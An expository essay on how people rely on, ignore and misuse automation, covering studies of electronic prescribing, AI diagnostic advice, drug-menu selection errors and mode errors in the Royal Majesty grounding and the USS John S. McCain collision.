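Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that a large body of experiments supports each of the three ideas in the title, which had come under the same attack. Researchers can measure them through people's behaviour, physical signals such as heart rate, and people's ratings of their own state. These measures are distinct from how well someone does the job. Two pilots can fly equally well while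 one is close to their limit, and knowing which one helps predict who will fail when something else goes wrong.

The reply works better for laboratory research than for accident reports. Parasuraman's 1993 experiment could have weakened the theory. People using automation of constant reliability might have caught as many failures as people using automation whose reliability alternated, or they might have missed just as many when monitoring was their only task. An investigator who attributes a crash to complacency makes no prediction that could fail in this way. But measuring a person's attention does not establish how much attention was enough, so the reply does not answer Moray and Inagaki's objection.

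Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers spend less effort on inferring states of mind and more on describing what people do. Twenty years later, in *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extended this criticism to most of their field. They object to the common habit of treating people as parts of a work system, which they trace to Newton and to the French physician Julien Offray de la Mettrie, writing in 1747. This habit makes a person who stops checking look like a worn-out part, and makes it easy to forget that they may have had a good reason to do something else.

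### Evidence that imperfect aids still help

If most reliance is reasonable, people who work with good automation should do better overall than people without it, even counting the errors they let through. Skitka's students did better with automation, and so did the Swedish radiologists who screened with AI. The largest body of evidence is on computerised prescribing, where doctors enter drug orders on a screen and the system may warn about allergies, interactions or doses.

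*The impact of health information technology on prescribing errors in hospitals* (Devin, Cleary and Cullinan, 2020) reviewed 35 studies that compared electronic prescribing systems with paper. The median odds ratio was 0.24, so in the middle study the odds of an error were about a quarter of those with paper. If 20% of paper prescriptions contained an error, about 6% of electronic ones would. Only one study found more errors with the electronic system. Full ordering systems that gave warnings or advice had a median odds ratio of 0.16 across 18 studies, compared with 0.65 for those without. This suggests that the advice itself helps, although the second figure comes from only three studies.

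The designs are weak. Twenty-two of the studies compared error rates before and after a hospital switched systems, so other changes in the meantime could have contributed. Devin and colleagues judged two studies to be at low risk of bias and 14 at high risk, though the median hardly differed between the groups. The results also varied widely, with the middle half of the odds ratios ranging from 0.03 to 0.57.

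The meaning of "error" varied even more. Before the switch, the recorded error rate was 0.1% in some studies and over 90% in others. Many studies counted incomplete prescriptions together with wrong drugs and wrong doses, and a screen can eliminate incomplete prescriptions by refusing unfinished forms. The review did not examine whether patients came to less harm. Its results are also weak evidence about reliance, because a hospital could cut its errors by three-quarters whether its prescribers check every suggestion or none.

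An aid can be too unreliable to help. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled results from 20 studies of aids that detect or diagnose problems. Below a reliability of about 70%, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability made more difference when people had a heavy workload, which suggests that they relied on the aid more when they were busy. The earlier calculation from Skitka's students gives a break-even point of around 80%, which is fairly close given how different the tasks were.

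The 70% figure is an average over laboratory tasks, so it is a poor rule for buying equipment. An aid that is right 75% of the time should help someone who would be right 60% of the time alone, but it could easily mislead someone who would be right 95% of the time. A reliability percentage also means little when the event is rare. If one scan in 1,000 shows a dangerous fault, a warning light that never comes on is right 99.9% of the time but misses every fault.

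### Ignored alarms and unused advice

People who hold this view point out that people also die when operators reject good automation. In January 1987 a Conrail locomotive crew ran past stop signals at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 16 people died. Someone had taped over the cab whistle that should have warned the crew. The crew had also been smoking marijuana, so the tape was only part of the cause, but people will sooner or later silence a warning they find annoying.

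Hospitals have a milder version of the same problem. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. In a Dutch study that Devin and colleagues reviewed, prescribers overrode alerts because of alert fatigue, meaning they saw so many warnings that they stopped paying attention to them.

Some overriding of alerts is reasonable too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one order in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an alert fires on 99% of dangerous orders and 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 orders, the alert fires on 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and on 4,995 safe ones, so only about one alert in 51 is real. A doctor who dismisses an alert after a quick look is usually right, but dismisses the real one in the same way. The high override rates alone therefore don't show how much of the problem is under-reliance, since many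 of the alerts should have been overridden.

An experiment with known right answers avoids this difficulty. Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through the German professional association, with an average of 15 years' experience. Each rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". After each rating, the screen showed where an AI system supposedly placed the lesion, and they could change their rating. The dermatologists knew that the system was about 80% accurate. Küper had set the advice in advance so that it was wrong on five of the 24 pictures.

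The dermatologists barely used the advice. Their accuracy rose from roughly 64% to 65%, while copying every suggestion would have given them 79%. When a dermatologist was wrong at first and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right at first and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of 569 cases. The average weight of advice was about 0.1, compared with 0.51 among Rosbach's pathologists.

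The scoring exaggerates the reluctance somewhat. Küper counted any slider position between 41 and 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved towards the correct advice but stayed near the middle got no credit. The dermatologists were also unpaid volunteers judging pictures online, with no patient to examine and nothing at stake. They may have believed they were more than 64% accurate, in which case an adviser with 80% accuracy would not have seemed very useful. Still, the gap is too large for the scoring alone to explain, and dermatologists with more than five years' experience gained the same amount from the advice as their junior colleagues.

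Other doctors have behaved differently. The language-model tool that Chanda and colleagues tested made physicians more accurate, but it also led to false reliance on its answers. That tool cited sources, while Küper's gave a position on a slider. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in reliance to the citations alone. But the comparison means that nobody can call doctors in general over-reliant or under-reliant, because reliance depends on the tool, the task and the doctor.

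In a study that tests only bad advice, people who reject all advice can look the same as people who reject only bad advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five public data sets, including one on judging art with an AI's help. Participants who held up best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A hospital that trained its staff only to resist wrong suggestions could end up with staff who reject all suggestions and miss cancers that the system would have found.

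### When failures are rare and grave

The evidence so far supports the claim that people often benefit from imperfect automation and often use it less than they should. It does not show that they check the automation enough, because the benefit is an average over all cases, and whether people check enough depends on the few cases in which the automation fails.

In Küper's study, for example, dermatologists' accuracy rose by three points on pictures with correct advice and fell by seven on pictures with wrong advice. Overall it rose by one point, because correct advice was much more common. Like Skitka's score, this measure counts every error equally, although calling a melanoma benign can be fatal and calling a harmless mole malignant usually leads only to a biopsy. If most of the wrong suggestions had called melanomas benign, the same one-point gain could have meant more deaths.

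The prescribing studies show a similar pattern. In a British intensive care unit, the odds of an error fell by about a quarter after the hospital introduced computerised ordering, but overdose errors that could have caused serious injury or death increased. Devin and colleagues also mention a children's intensive care unit where the death rate rose after a new ordering system disrupted the way staff worked.

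The argument for reasonable reliance also assumes that people know roughly how often the automation fails. They cannot learn this from experience when failures are rare. An aid that fails once in 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 cases without a failure, and someone who has watched it do so cannot tell it from an aid that fails once in 100,000. The difference hardly matters if a failure costs $200. It does matter if a failure costs $10 million, because the invented check is then worthwhile until the failure rate falls to one in ten million, and 1,000 cases without a failure come nowhere near establishing a rate that low. Even this assumes that the person notices every failure, and someone who has stopped checking will see a clean record whether or not the automation fails.

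Failure rates can also change. In one data set that Liu reanalysed, people played chess with an AI's advice, and the researchers made the advice worse partway through. The players' results dropped sharply and then partly recovered over the next ten trials. Their earlier reliance had been reasonable, but it hurt them as soon as the advice got worse. Chess players get fairly quick evidence that their advice has gone bad, but the technologists at Cedars-Sinai had no such evidence for 18 months. They could learn nothing about the new protocol from the scanner's record before February 2008.

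By Moray and Inagaki's standard, reading the dose index before each perfusion scan was well worth doing, because it takes a few seconds and could have prevented harm ranging from hair loss to cataracts. But that holds only if reading the number would have led somebody to catch the overdose. For a technologist who did not know what the number should have been, *c* was close to zero, and when *c* is zero a check is worth nothing, however great the harm. Whether it was reasonable for the staff not to look therefore depends partly on whether they would have recognized the overdose from the number.

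## The view that screen layout causes wrong selections

People who blame the interface start with a kind of mistake that neither complacency nor misplaced trust explains well. Someone knows what they want but selects something else because the two items are next to each other, look alike, or have moved since last time. On a screen, this is called a selection error. Psychologists had already described the problem in aircraft cockpits in the 1940s.

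### From levers to menus

In July 1945 Paul Fitts and Walter Grether came to Wright Field, a military airfield in Ohio, to start a psychology branch in its medical laboratory. Two years later Fitts and Richard Jones used interviews and written reports to study 460 errors that pilots had made with aircraft controls, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022). In half of the errors, the pilot operated the wrong control, such as by lowering the wing flaps instead of the landing gear. In nearly a fifth, the pilot moved the right control too far, too little or too slowly.

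These mistakes were usually called pilot error. Fitts and Jones thought they came from the gap between how other people assumed pilots worked and how pilots actually worked. Every pilot made such mistakes at some time, so an air force could not eliminate them by removing careless pilots. It could change the controls, though, and Alphonse Chapanis, another psychologist at the laboratory, had already designed knobs that pilots could tell apart by touch.

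TIME's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* describes an accident at Shannon Airport in Ireland. A Pan American airliner was taxiing to the terminal after a normal landing when the pilot called for flaps up. The copilot pulled the landing-gear lever instead, and the wheels folded. The aircraft was a Constellation, which had its landing-gear lever where the DC-4 had its flap lever. The copilot had flown many hours in DC-4s, and reaching there for the flaps had become automatic.

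Pilots' own accounts are good evidence of what kinds of error happen, but not of how often they happen. Pilots can report only errors that they noticed, remembered and survived, and nobody counted how often they pulled the right lever. The U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), a companion study of 270 errors in reading instruments, also relied on interviews and written reports.

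*Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the original questions to cover driving and computer use as well as flying. The types of control error also applied outside the cockpit, more so than the types of instrument-reading error, and the types of control error in cars and on computers were very similar.

### How a list leads to the wrong choice

Much of the recent evidence comes from hospital prescribing software. A doctor types the first letters of a drug's name, the program lists the drugs that match, and the doctor clicks one. The doctor then chooses the strength, form, route of administration and timing from further lists or by accepting the program's defaults. A single prescription can take half a dozen selections.

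The simplest failure is clicking the row above or below the intended one. A program may also cut off a long list, so that it shows a similar drug but not the right one. Julia Scott, a pharmacist who leads on informatics at an English hospital trust, wonders whether people facing a long menu pick the first item that looks about right. She was speaking to The Pharmaceutical Journal for *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?*.

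Searching by a few letters can list together drugs whose names begin differently. Gabapentin and pregabalin both treat epilepsy and nerve pain, but at different doses. In Scott's example, a doctor who types "gaba" gets both, because those letters also occur in the middle of pregabalin, while "gabap" brings up gabapentin alone. This assumes a program that looks for the letters anywhere in a name. A program that matched only the beginnings of names would not offer pregabalin. So the chance of confusing the two drugs depends on a search rule that most prescribers have probably never thought about.

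Staff who record a penicillin allergy, so that nobody gives the patient antibiotics of that family, can select penicillamine by mistake. Penicillamine is an unrelated drug for severe rheumatoid arthritis and for Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body. The *National patient safety alert* (20 November 2025) from NHS England, which runs England's National Health Service, describes two ways this error can happen. In some systems, staff search for an allergy by drug name. Penicillin is the name of a group of drugs, so the search leaves it out, and someone who types "penicill" sees only penicillamine. Other systems put drugs and groups in one alphabetical list, where penicillamine comes above penicillin.

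NHS England found 315 relevant incident reports from 2021 to 2023. In one case, a prescriber ordered penicillin for a nursing-home resident with an infection, and the resident died of an allergic reaction. The resident was known to be allergic to penicillin, but the family doctor's record listed the allergy as penicillamine. Reporters classed all the other incidents as low or no harm, which NHS England credits to staff who spotted the mistake in time.

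The wrong entry also undermines a later safeguard. Anyone who checks a new prescription against the allergy record finds no penicillin allergy, and the doctor who then orders the antibiotic has made no selection error. Because services share records, the wrong entry can spread to other clinics.

NHS England asked for a clinical review of each patient with the suspect entry and gave organisations until 20 November 2026 to finish. Replacing "penicillamine" with "penicillin" in every record would introduce new errors, because a few patients really are allergic to penicillamine. About 6% of people also have a penicillin allergy label in their records, and up to 90–95% of those labels are probably wrong, so a careless correction would deny more patients the antibiotic that suits them best.

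The last of these mechanisms is the default, a value that stands unless the user changes it, like the scanner setting at Cedars-Sinai. *Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which investigated patient safety incidents in England, describes one such case. Felicity, a four-year-old with a heart condition, needed a blood thinner called dalteparin. She weighed 15.2 kilograms, and the doctor correctly calculated a dose of 1,520 units, at 100 units per kilogram, and rounded it down to 1,500. The hospital had adapted its prescribing software from adult wards, and a quick list on the screen offered adult strengths. The doctor selected the 15,000-unit syringe, intending to change the dose to 1,500 units, but did not change it. Felicity received ten times the intended dose on five occasions over a weekend, and a scan then showed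 a new bleed in her brain.

Other staff did check the dose. A pharmacist thought it looked high, consulted the standard reference book, saw the "15" and missed the extra zero. Several nurses questioned the dose, and each time a colleague reassured them that pharmacy had approved it and pointed to the doctor's note on the screen, "as per discussion with haematology". The note referred to the treatment plan, but staff read it as approval of the dose. A nurse caught the error after noticing that the box of syringes had a purple banner, which was unfamiliar on a children's ward. This case is hard to reconcile with the view that people stop looking, because several of them looked and were wrongly reassured by the information on the screen.

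### What the person meant to choose

On 8 May 2024 a doctor at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London prescribed sodium acid phosphate instead of sodium chloride (common salt) to Sidra Aliabase, a very premature baby less than three weeks old. The dose was about five times the recommended one for a baby of that size. Excess phosphate binds calcium in the blood, and low calcium slows the heart. Sidra's undiagnosed long QT syndrome, an inherited heart rhythm disorder, made the effect worse.

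Blood tests showed low calcium from about 2 am on 9 May, but staff did not recognise it until about 6:20 pm. A pharmacist noticed the prescribing error at around 11:30 and, about three hours later, told the doctor that sodium chloride had probably been the right drug. The doctor reduced the phosphate instead of stopping it and did not tell the consultant who was trying to work out why Sidra's heart was slowing. Sidra died just after midnight.

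The doctor told the inquest that they had chosen the wrong drug from the drop-down menu. In *Sidra Aliabase*, the coroner, Wilcox (2026), recorded an accident to which neglect contributed. Among the remaining concerns, Wilcox listed that drop-down menus make mix-ups between drugs with similar names more likely. That concern rests on the doctor's account. The report does not compare menus with any other way of prescribing or explain the fivefold dose.

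A menu's layout can explain why the wrong drug was selected, but not why blood results went unread for a day or why the dose was lowered after a pharmacist had advised that the drug was wrong. Ashifa Trivedi, a children's pharmacist quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Prescribing error led to death of baby, says coroner*, criticised a system that left one pharmacist repeatedly trying to reach one doctor. The hospital has since trained staff on phosphate prescribing, but Trivedi warned that the same sequence of events might still happen with another drug. A better menu might have prevented the death, but so might a working check at any of several points.

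In both London and Hawaii, calling the wrong selection a slip requires knowing what the person meant to choose, and in Hawaii that was later disputed. On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across the state carried a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that said "this is not a drill". The correction took 38 minutes. State officials explained that an employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, running a test during a shift change, had picked the live alert from a drop-down menu instead of the test version. The alert soon became a common example of bad screen design.

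At the end of that month, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks, published preliminary findings that complicated this explanation. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message that contained both the word "exercise" and the sentence from the real alert saying that this was not a drill. In a written statement, the employee said they had not heard "exercise" and had believed the attack was real. If so, the employee chose the item they intended to choose, based on a false belief, and moving the two menu items further apart would not have prevented the alert.

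The Commission could not determine whether the employee had clicked the wrong line or believed that a missile was coming, because the employee had declined to speak to its staff. Colleagues on the same shift had understood that it was a drill. The software asked for confirmation in the same words whether the alert was a test or live, so the question could not have helped an employee who had clicked the wrong line. An employee who believed that a missile was coming would have answered yes whatever the wording.

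### How often prescribers pick the wrong item

Incident reports don't help much in estimating how common these errors are. Bryony Dean Franklin, a professor of medication safety at University College London, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that staff report only about one prescribing error in 100. The journal asked NHS England for ten years of data on confusions between similar drug names, and the figures did not show an increase as electronic prescribing spread. But the NHS ran two reporting systems at once for part of that time, and neither had a category for such errors.

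Franklin suspects that prescribing errors now happen at a different step. With pen and paper, a doctor usually wrote the right drug, but a nurse or pharmacist might misread the handwriting. Now the mistake is more likely to happen when the doctor picks from the menu. Franklin and Puaar's 2019 study of an English teaching hospital fits this. After the hospital switched from paper, wrong doses and illegible or incomplete orders became less common, while wrong drugs, wrong formulations, duplicates and omissions became more common.

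Audits, in which pharmacists check the prescriptions themselves, give better counts. Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues (2013), in *The safety of electronic prescribing*, reviewed 629 admissions at two Sydney teaching hospitals that used different commercial systems. Three pharmacists from outside the hospitals examined medication charts every day and found 1,164 prescribing errors. The researchers classed 493 of these (42.4%) as system-related, meaning that the software's design had very probably contributed and that another cause, such as not knowing the drug, was unlikely. Selection errors were the most common type of system-related error, accounting for 214 of them (43.4%) and about 18% of all prescribing errors.

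Most of these errors were minor. In one of the two systems, well over half of the selection errors were wrong strengths, such as a 5 mg tablet for a 4 mg dose. Only 11 of the 493 system-related errors were potentially serious. In one, a doctor editing an order for a saline drip into a vein selected the epidural route, which would have sent the saline into the space around the spinal cord. In another, a doctor ordered an asthma drug as an injection into a vein when the patient should have inhaled it. Ward staff had noticed only 66 of the 493 errors before the auditors did, including only three of the 11 potentially serious ones.

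At the hospital using CSC MedChart, most doctors built each order piece by piece from lists. At the other, Cerner Millennium steered doctors towards complete ready-made orders, which they could then edit. Westbrook and colleagues report that the rate of selection errors was four times as high with MedChart as with Cerner, and suggest that software with fewer menu choices may be safer.

The fourfold figure, though, is an odds ratio that compares selection errors with the other system-related errors at the same hospital. Per 100 admissions there were about 38 selection errors with MedChart and 22 with Cerner, which is less than twice as many. The Cerner hospital had more system-related errors in total, about 101 per 100 admissions against 71. Doctors there made more mistakes when editing ready-made orders and more often left a default time or date unchanged. For example, an antibiotic ordered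 at 3 p.m. could have its first dose set for 8 a.m. the next day unless the doctor noticed. The hospitals also differed in their patients and in which drugs they kept on paper, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better. It suggests that removing menu choices can shift errors to other steps.

One order shows how selection and editing errors combine. A doctor wanted 1 ml of nystatin, an antifungal drug, as oral drops four times a day. The doctor chose nystatin cream, which was at the top of a long menu, and then edited the order. The order in the patient's chart was for 10 ml of cream every four days, so the form, dose, route and frequency were all wrong.

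The reviewers inferred the causes of errors from the orders, without watching these doctors choose. They counted an error as system-related when the drug had nothing to do with the patient's illness but was directly above or below a likely one in the menu. This method is sensible, but the reviewers had to assume that prescribers confuse neighbouring items, so the audit cannot also prove that they do. The reviewers probably missed some selection errors too, because a wrong drug that happened to suit the patient would not have stood out.

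System-related errors offset much of the software's benefit. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, an earlier report on the two hospitals, shows that clinical errors, such as wrong drugs and doses, rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission on the wards that received the software. Without the system-related errors, the rate would have been 0.83. Total errors still fell by more than half because incomplete and improper orders largely disappeared.

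### Whether users adapt

Doctors might learn which parts of the screen lead to mistakes, in which case selection errors would be a problem only in the first few months of use. Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*. Pharmacists reviewed 35,322 orders on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital, first in the 70 days after it introduced electronic prescribing in 2016, then one year and four years later. The rates include only errors that could have caused at least moderate harm, so they are not comparable with those from Sydney. The last column below covers errors in the same data that the reviewers did not attribute to the software.

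| Time since introduction | Orders reviewed | Technology-related errors per 100 orders | Other errors per 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 70 days | 15,844 | 1.49 | 3.2 |
| One year | 8,882 | 0.87 | 2.5 |
| Four years | 10,596 | 1.11 | 1.5 |

Technology-related errors fell by about 40% in the first year. At four years, the rate was about 20% below the starting rate, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the apparent rise after the first year may be due to chance as well. Other errors more than halved over the same four years, so prescribing at the hospital was improving in general, but technology-related errors did not improve with the rest after the first year.

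Even the early fall in errors probably overstates how much doctors learned. Many of the first errors came from the changeover, when staff were copying paper charts into the new system and using both at once, and these would have declined even if no one had learned anything. New junior doctors also arrive every year and have to learn the same menus. Raban and colleagues conclude that hospitals should change the software where they can, since training would have to continue indefinitely. The evidence comes from a single hospital that also upgraded its system over the period, but it gives little reason to expect users to adapt.

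It also limits what better menus could achieve. Selection errors were among the more common kinds, but at all three points the most frequent cause was a way of working that paper had not required. Mainly, doctors prescribed without looking at the patient's up-to-date list of drugs, often because they were ordering from a ready-made set that hid part of the list. Patients then got a second order for a drug they were already taking. This is also a layout fault, but rearranging the drug menu would not fix it.

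Technology-related errors were more common among the more serious errors, making up 27% of those with potential for moderate harm and 64% (119 of 185) of those with potential for major or serious harm. In 2021, pharmacists entered all 428 faulty orders into a test copy of the system. For about a third, the software now provided help that should have prevented the error, such as a pre-filled dose or a warning, but it blocked only ten orders outright.

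### The missing standard in England

Nobody in England has specified what prescribing software must do to avoid such errors. On 27 November 2025, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) published a review of 63 reports involving electronic patient records by itself and its predecessor, HSIB. It found that the risks had persisted despite national recommendations, that people used terms such as "usability" inconsistently, and that hospitals had little guidance on design. NHS England replied, in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic patient records pose risk to patient safety, watchdog warns*, that the systems were a huge step forward from paper and that it would consider what further action to take.

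HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026) found no core national patient safety standards for the design of the software or its purchase by hospitals. Two mandatory standards exist, one for manufacturers and one for hospitals, but they cover risk management. They require a hazard log and a written case that the system is safe, and no national body enforces them. Manufacturers declare their own compliance, and the organisation that runs the NHS purchasing list does not check it. A hospital could meet both standards and still have an allergy search that offers only penicillamine.

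Hospitals also adapt the software after they buy it, and several manufacturers told HSSIB that responsibility for safety passes to the hospital at that point. In civil aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer must approve changes to safety-critical software. Tests of NHS systems have found that hospitals with the same product vary markedly in how well it guards against dangerous prescriptions. A design standard for manufacturers alone would leave that variation in place, which is presumably why HSSIB recommended both national minimum requirements and more help for hospitals.

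Lessons also spread slowly. A hospital pharmacist reported the penicillamine problem in 2019, six years before the national alert. HSSIB searched the national incident database and found 127 reports of incidents attributed to prescribing software, but most had too little detail to show what had gone wrong. A committee of children's doctors and pharmacists said that "nothing has materially changed" for prescribers and patients since HSIB's report on Felicity.

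### Which layout changes work

There is much less evidence for the remedies than for the problem. The oldest remedy, which pharmacists call tall-man lettering, is to capitalize the part of a drug name that differs from similar names, as in penicillAMINE. Scott says there is some evidence that it helps, though it does not remove the risk. It cannot help a doctor who clicks from habit without reading the name. It also does not suit every pair of names. "Chloride" and "acid phosphate" already look quite different, and a doctor still chose one instead of the other.

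Requiring more typed letters before the list appears would separate gabapentin from pregabalin, but how many letters it takes depends on the names.

| Drugs that prescribers may confuse | Text that matches both | Character that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Gabapentin and pregabalin | gaba | 5th |
| Sodium chloride and sodium acid phosphate | sodium, and a space | 8th |
| Penicillin and penicillamine | penicill | 9th |
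| Methylprednisolone acetate and methylprednisolone sodium succinate | methylprednisolone, and a space | 20th |

A five-letter minimum separates only the first pair. A nine-letter minimum would separate three, but every doctor would have to type nine letters for every drug, and Scott concedes that safety has to be balanced against ease of use. The last pair, from the Sydney audit, consists of two forms of the same steroid. The acetate is for injection into a joint or muscle and must never go into a vein. A doctor ordered it into a vein after overriding a warning that there were two forms, so adding an alert to the menu did not prevent that error either.

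Reordering lists looks more promising for pairs of drug names with long shared beginnings. Scott suggests breaking alphabetical order where necessary to keep penicillamine and penicillin apart. After the audit, the Sydney hospitals moved frequently used items to the top of long menus and changed some default times, and the maker of MedChart put its ready-made orders on the first screen. Westbrook and colleagues expected these changes to reduce errors but did not measure the effect. As the nystatin order shows, people who want something further down a list may select the item at the top by mistake, so putting the common drug first protects most patients but may increase the risk for the few who need the rare one.

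Removing the menu creates other problems. In January 2026 NHS England encouraged clinicians to use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes. Scott points out that a scribe could transcribe "penicillin" as "penicillamine". The clinician would then have to catch the wrong word in a finished transcript.

The largest measured improvement comes from having prescribers choose the condition before the drug. Touchdose, a tool from an Imperial College London spin-out, works this way. It then takes the patient's age and weight from the record, offers only suitable treatments and calculates the dose. A doctor treating low sodium should not be shown a phosphate. Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues (2025) studied the tool in children's care at a London teaching hospital and found errors in 1.2% of orders made with it, compared with 7.1% of standard orders, according to The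 Pharmaceutical Journal.

That is a sixfold difference, but the study was a before-and-after comparison with no random allocation, so the orders that went through the tool may have been easier. Franklin, one of the study's authors, has also worked on the tool. The figures cover prescribing errors of every kind, and dose calculation is a common source of error in children, so much of the improvement may have come from the tool's arithmetic. A prescriber can also pick the wrong condition, and would then see a plausible drug with a calculated dose. Franklin expects the tool to reduce confusion between similar names, which is reasonable for penicillin and penicillamine. The tool would help less with gabapentin and pregabalin, because it could properly offer either for epilepsy or nerve pain.

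## How displays hide what the automation is doing

When automation changes what it is doing and the display gives little or no sign of it, the user may choose the action they intended and still be wrong, because it suits a situation that no longer exists. This is a harder problem than clicking the wrong drug, because a doctor who does that can still read the drug's name on the screen afterwards.

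Many machines respond differently to the same input depending on their operating state, or mode. A *mode error* is acting as if the machine were in one mode when it is in another, such as pressing the accelerator to go forward when the car is in reverse. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, attributes these errors jointly to the user, who has lost track of the mode, and the system, which interprets the same input differently in different modes. Designers can therefore prevent some mode errors by giving systems fewer modes.

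An *automation surprise* occurs when automation does something its user did not expect. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed off its route. According to Barshi, part of the likely cause was that the autopilot stayed in the mode that holds a heading, and the pilots did not notice that it had never switched to the one that follows the planned route.

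Adding modes gives users more options, but Sarter and Woods point out in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that it also gives them more to learn and keep track of. Users can fail to recognise the current mode, or recognise it but misunderstand what it does. A bigger mode label helps only with the first problem.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot steered along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. Soon after departure, the navigator compared the GPS position with the one from Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land, and found that they were within about a mile of each other.

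About 52 minutes into the *Royal Majesty*'s voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good about 20 minutes later. The US National Transportation Safety Board could not establish why the cable failed (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997). The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where someone could have tripped over it.

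Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate did not allow for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The receiver chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. It could be connected to a louder external alarm, but the installer had not done this.

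Nothing changed on the console. The receiver marked its positions as invalid, but STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. STN Atlas expected a GPS receiver with no satellite signal to send blank positions, while Raytheon, which made the receiver, expected other equipment to check the mark. The autopilot therefore treated the receiver's estimates as satellite positions, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship on course.

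The autopilot also had a loud alarm for bad GPS data, set to sound when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position. But once the receiver was dead reckoning too, using the same compass and speed log, both positions had nearly the same error, so the alarm never sounded.

An east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship off its track by about half a mile an hour. The ship's Loran-C receiver was working, and the position it gave would have moved steadily away from the GPS position. If the autopilot had compared the two positions and sounded an alarm when they were two miles apart, it would have warned the crew after roughly four hours.

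The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they copied it from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the console. The chief officer testified to comparing GPS with Loran-C at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and finding the two positions about a mile apart. If the drift had been steady, they would have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

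Other signs followed that evening:

- At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar when and where the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes should have appeared. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 15 miles away, but glare from the sun prevented a visual check.
- Lookouts reported high red lights, which were radio towers on Nantucket Island, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports and did nothing.
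- The second officer told the captain that the next buoy had come into view when it had not, later explaining that they had "checked the GPS and was on track".
- The depth alarm would have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding at its usual setting of 3 metres. Someone had left it at zero, the setting for use in harbour.

At 10:25 p.m. the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

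This accident partly supports both the attention view and the interface view. Officers read the small GPS screen every hour for more than 30 hours. They knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them. The NTSB listed their over-reliance on the automation, poor training and design deficiencies as parts of the probable cause. The display's design also does not excuse the second officer's false report.

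But on earlier voyages the GPS signal had sometimes become erratic, which made the radar map jump about and usually set off the loud alarm. After three years of this, the crew could reasonably take a steady map and no alarm to mean that the GPS was working. The officers had no way of knowing that the alarm could not detect this kind of failure.

### Steering and thrust on the USS John S. McCain

The US Navy destroyer John S. McCain had a touch-screen system that let sailors steer and control speed from several stations on the bridge. In August 2017 the system issued 63 alerts, mostly about steering, and most were false alarms or quickly fixed. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for ProPublica in 2019, report that the captain, Alfredo Sanchez, had come to distrust the system's automated functions and often ran it in a backup mode. Normally, steering could move from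 one station to another only after sailors at both pressed a button. In backup mode, one station could take over steering without the other's agreement, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

Before dawn on 21 August, the ship was approaching the crowded Singapore Strait. Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, and ordered a sailor at the next station to take over speed control. During the transfer, control of the steering moved to that station too. Investigators concluded that somebody had pressed the wrong control, but the sailors denied it and the Navy never established exactly what happened.

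The helmsman turned the wheel, got no response and called out a loss of steering. The steering worked throughout, according to the NTSB findings reprinted by PassageMaker, but control had moved to another station. Each sailor's screen showed which station had control in a small box of green text only slightly larger than ordinary print. When control changed stations, the rudder moved from 3 degrees right to the centre, and the ship began to turn left.

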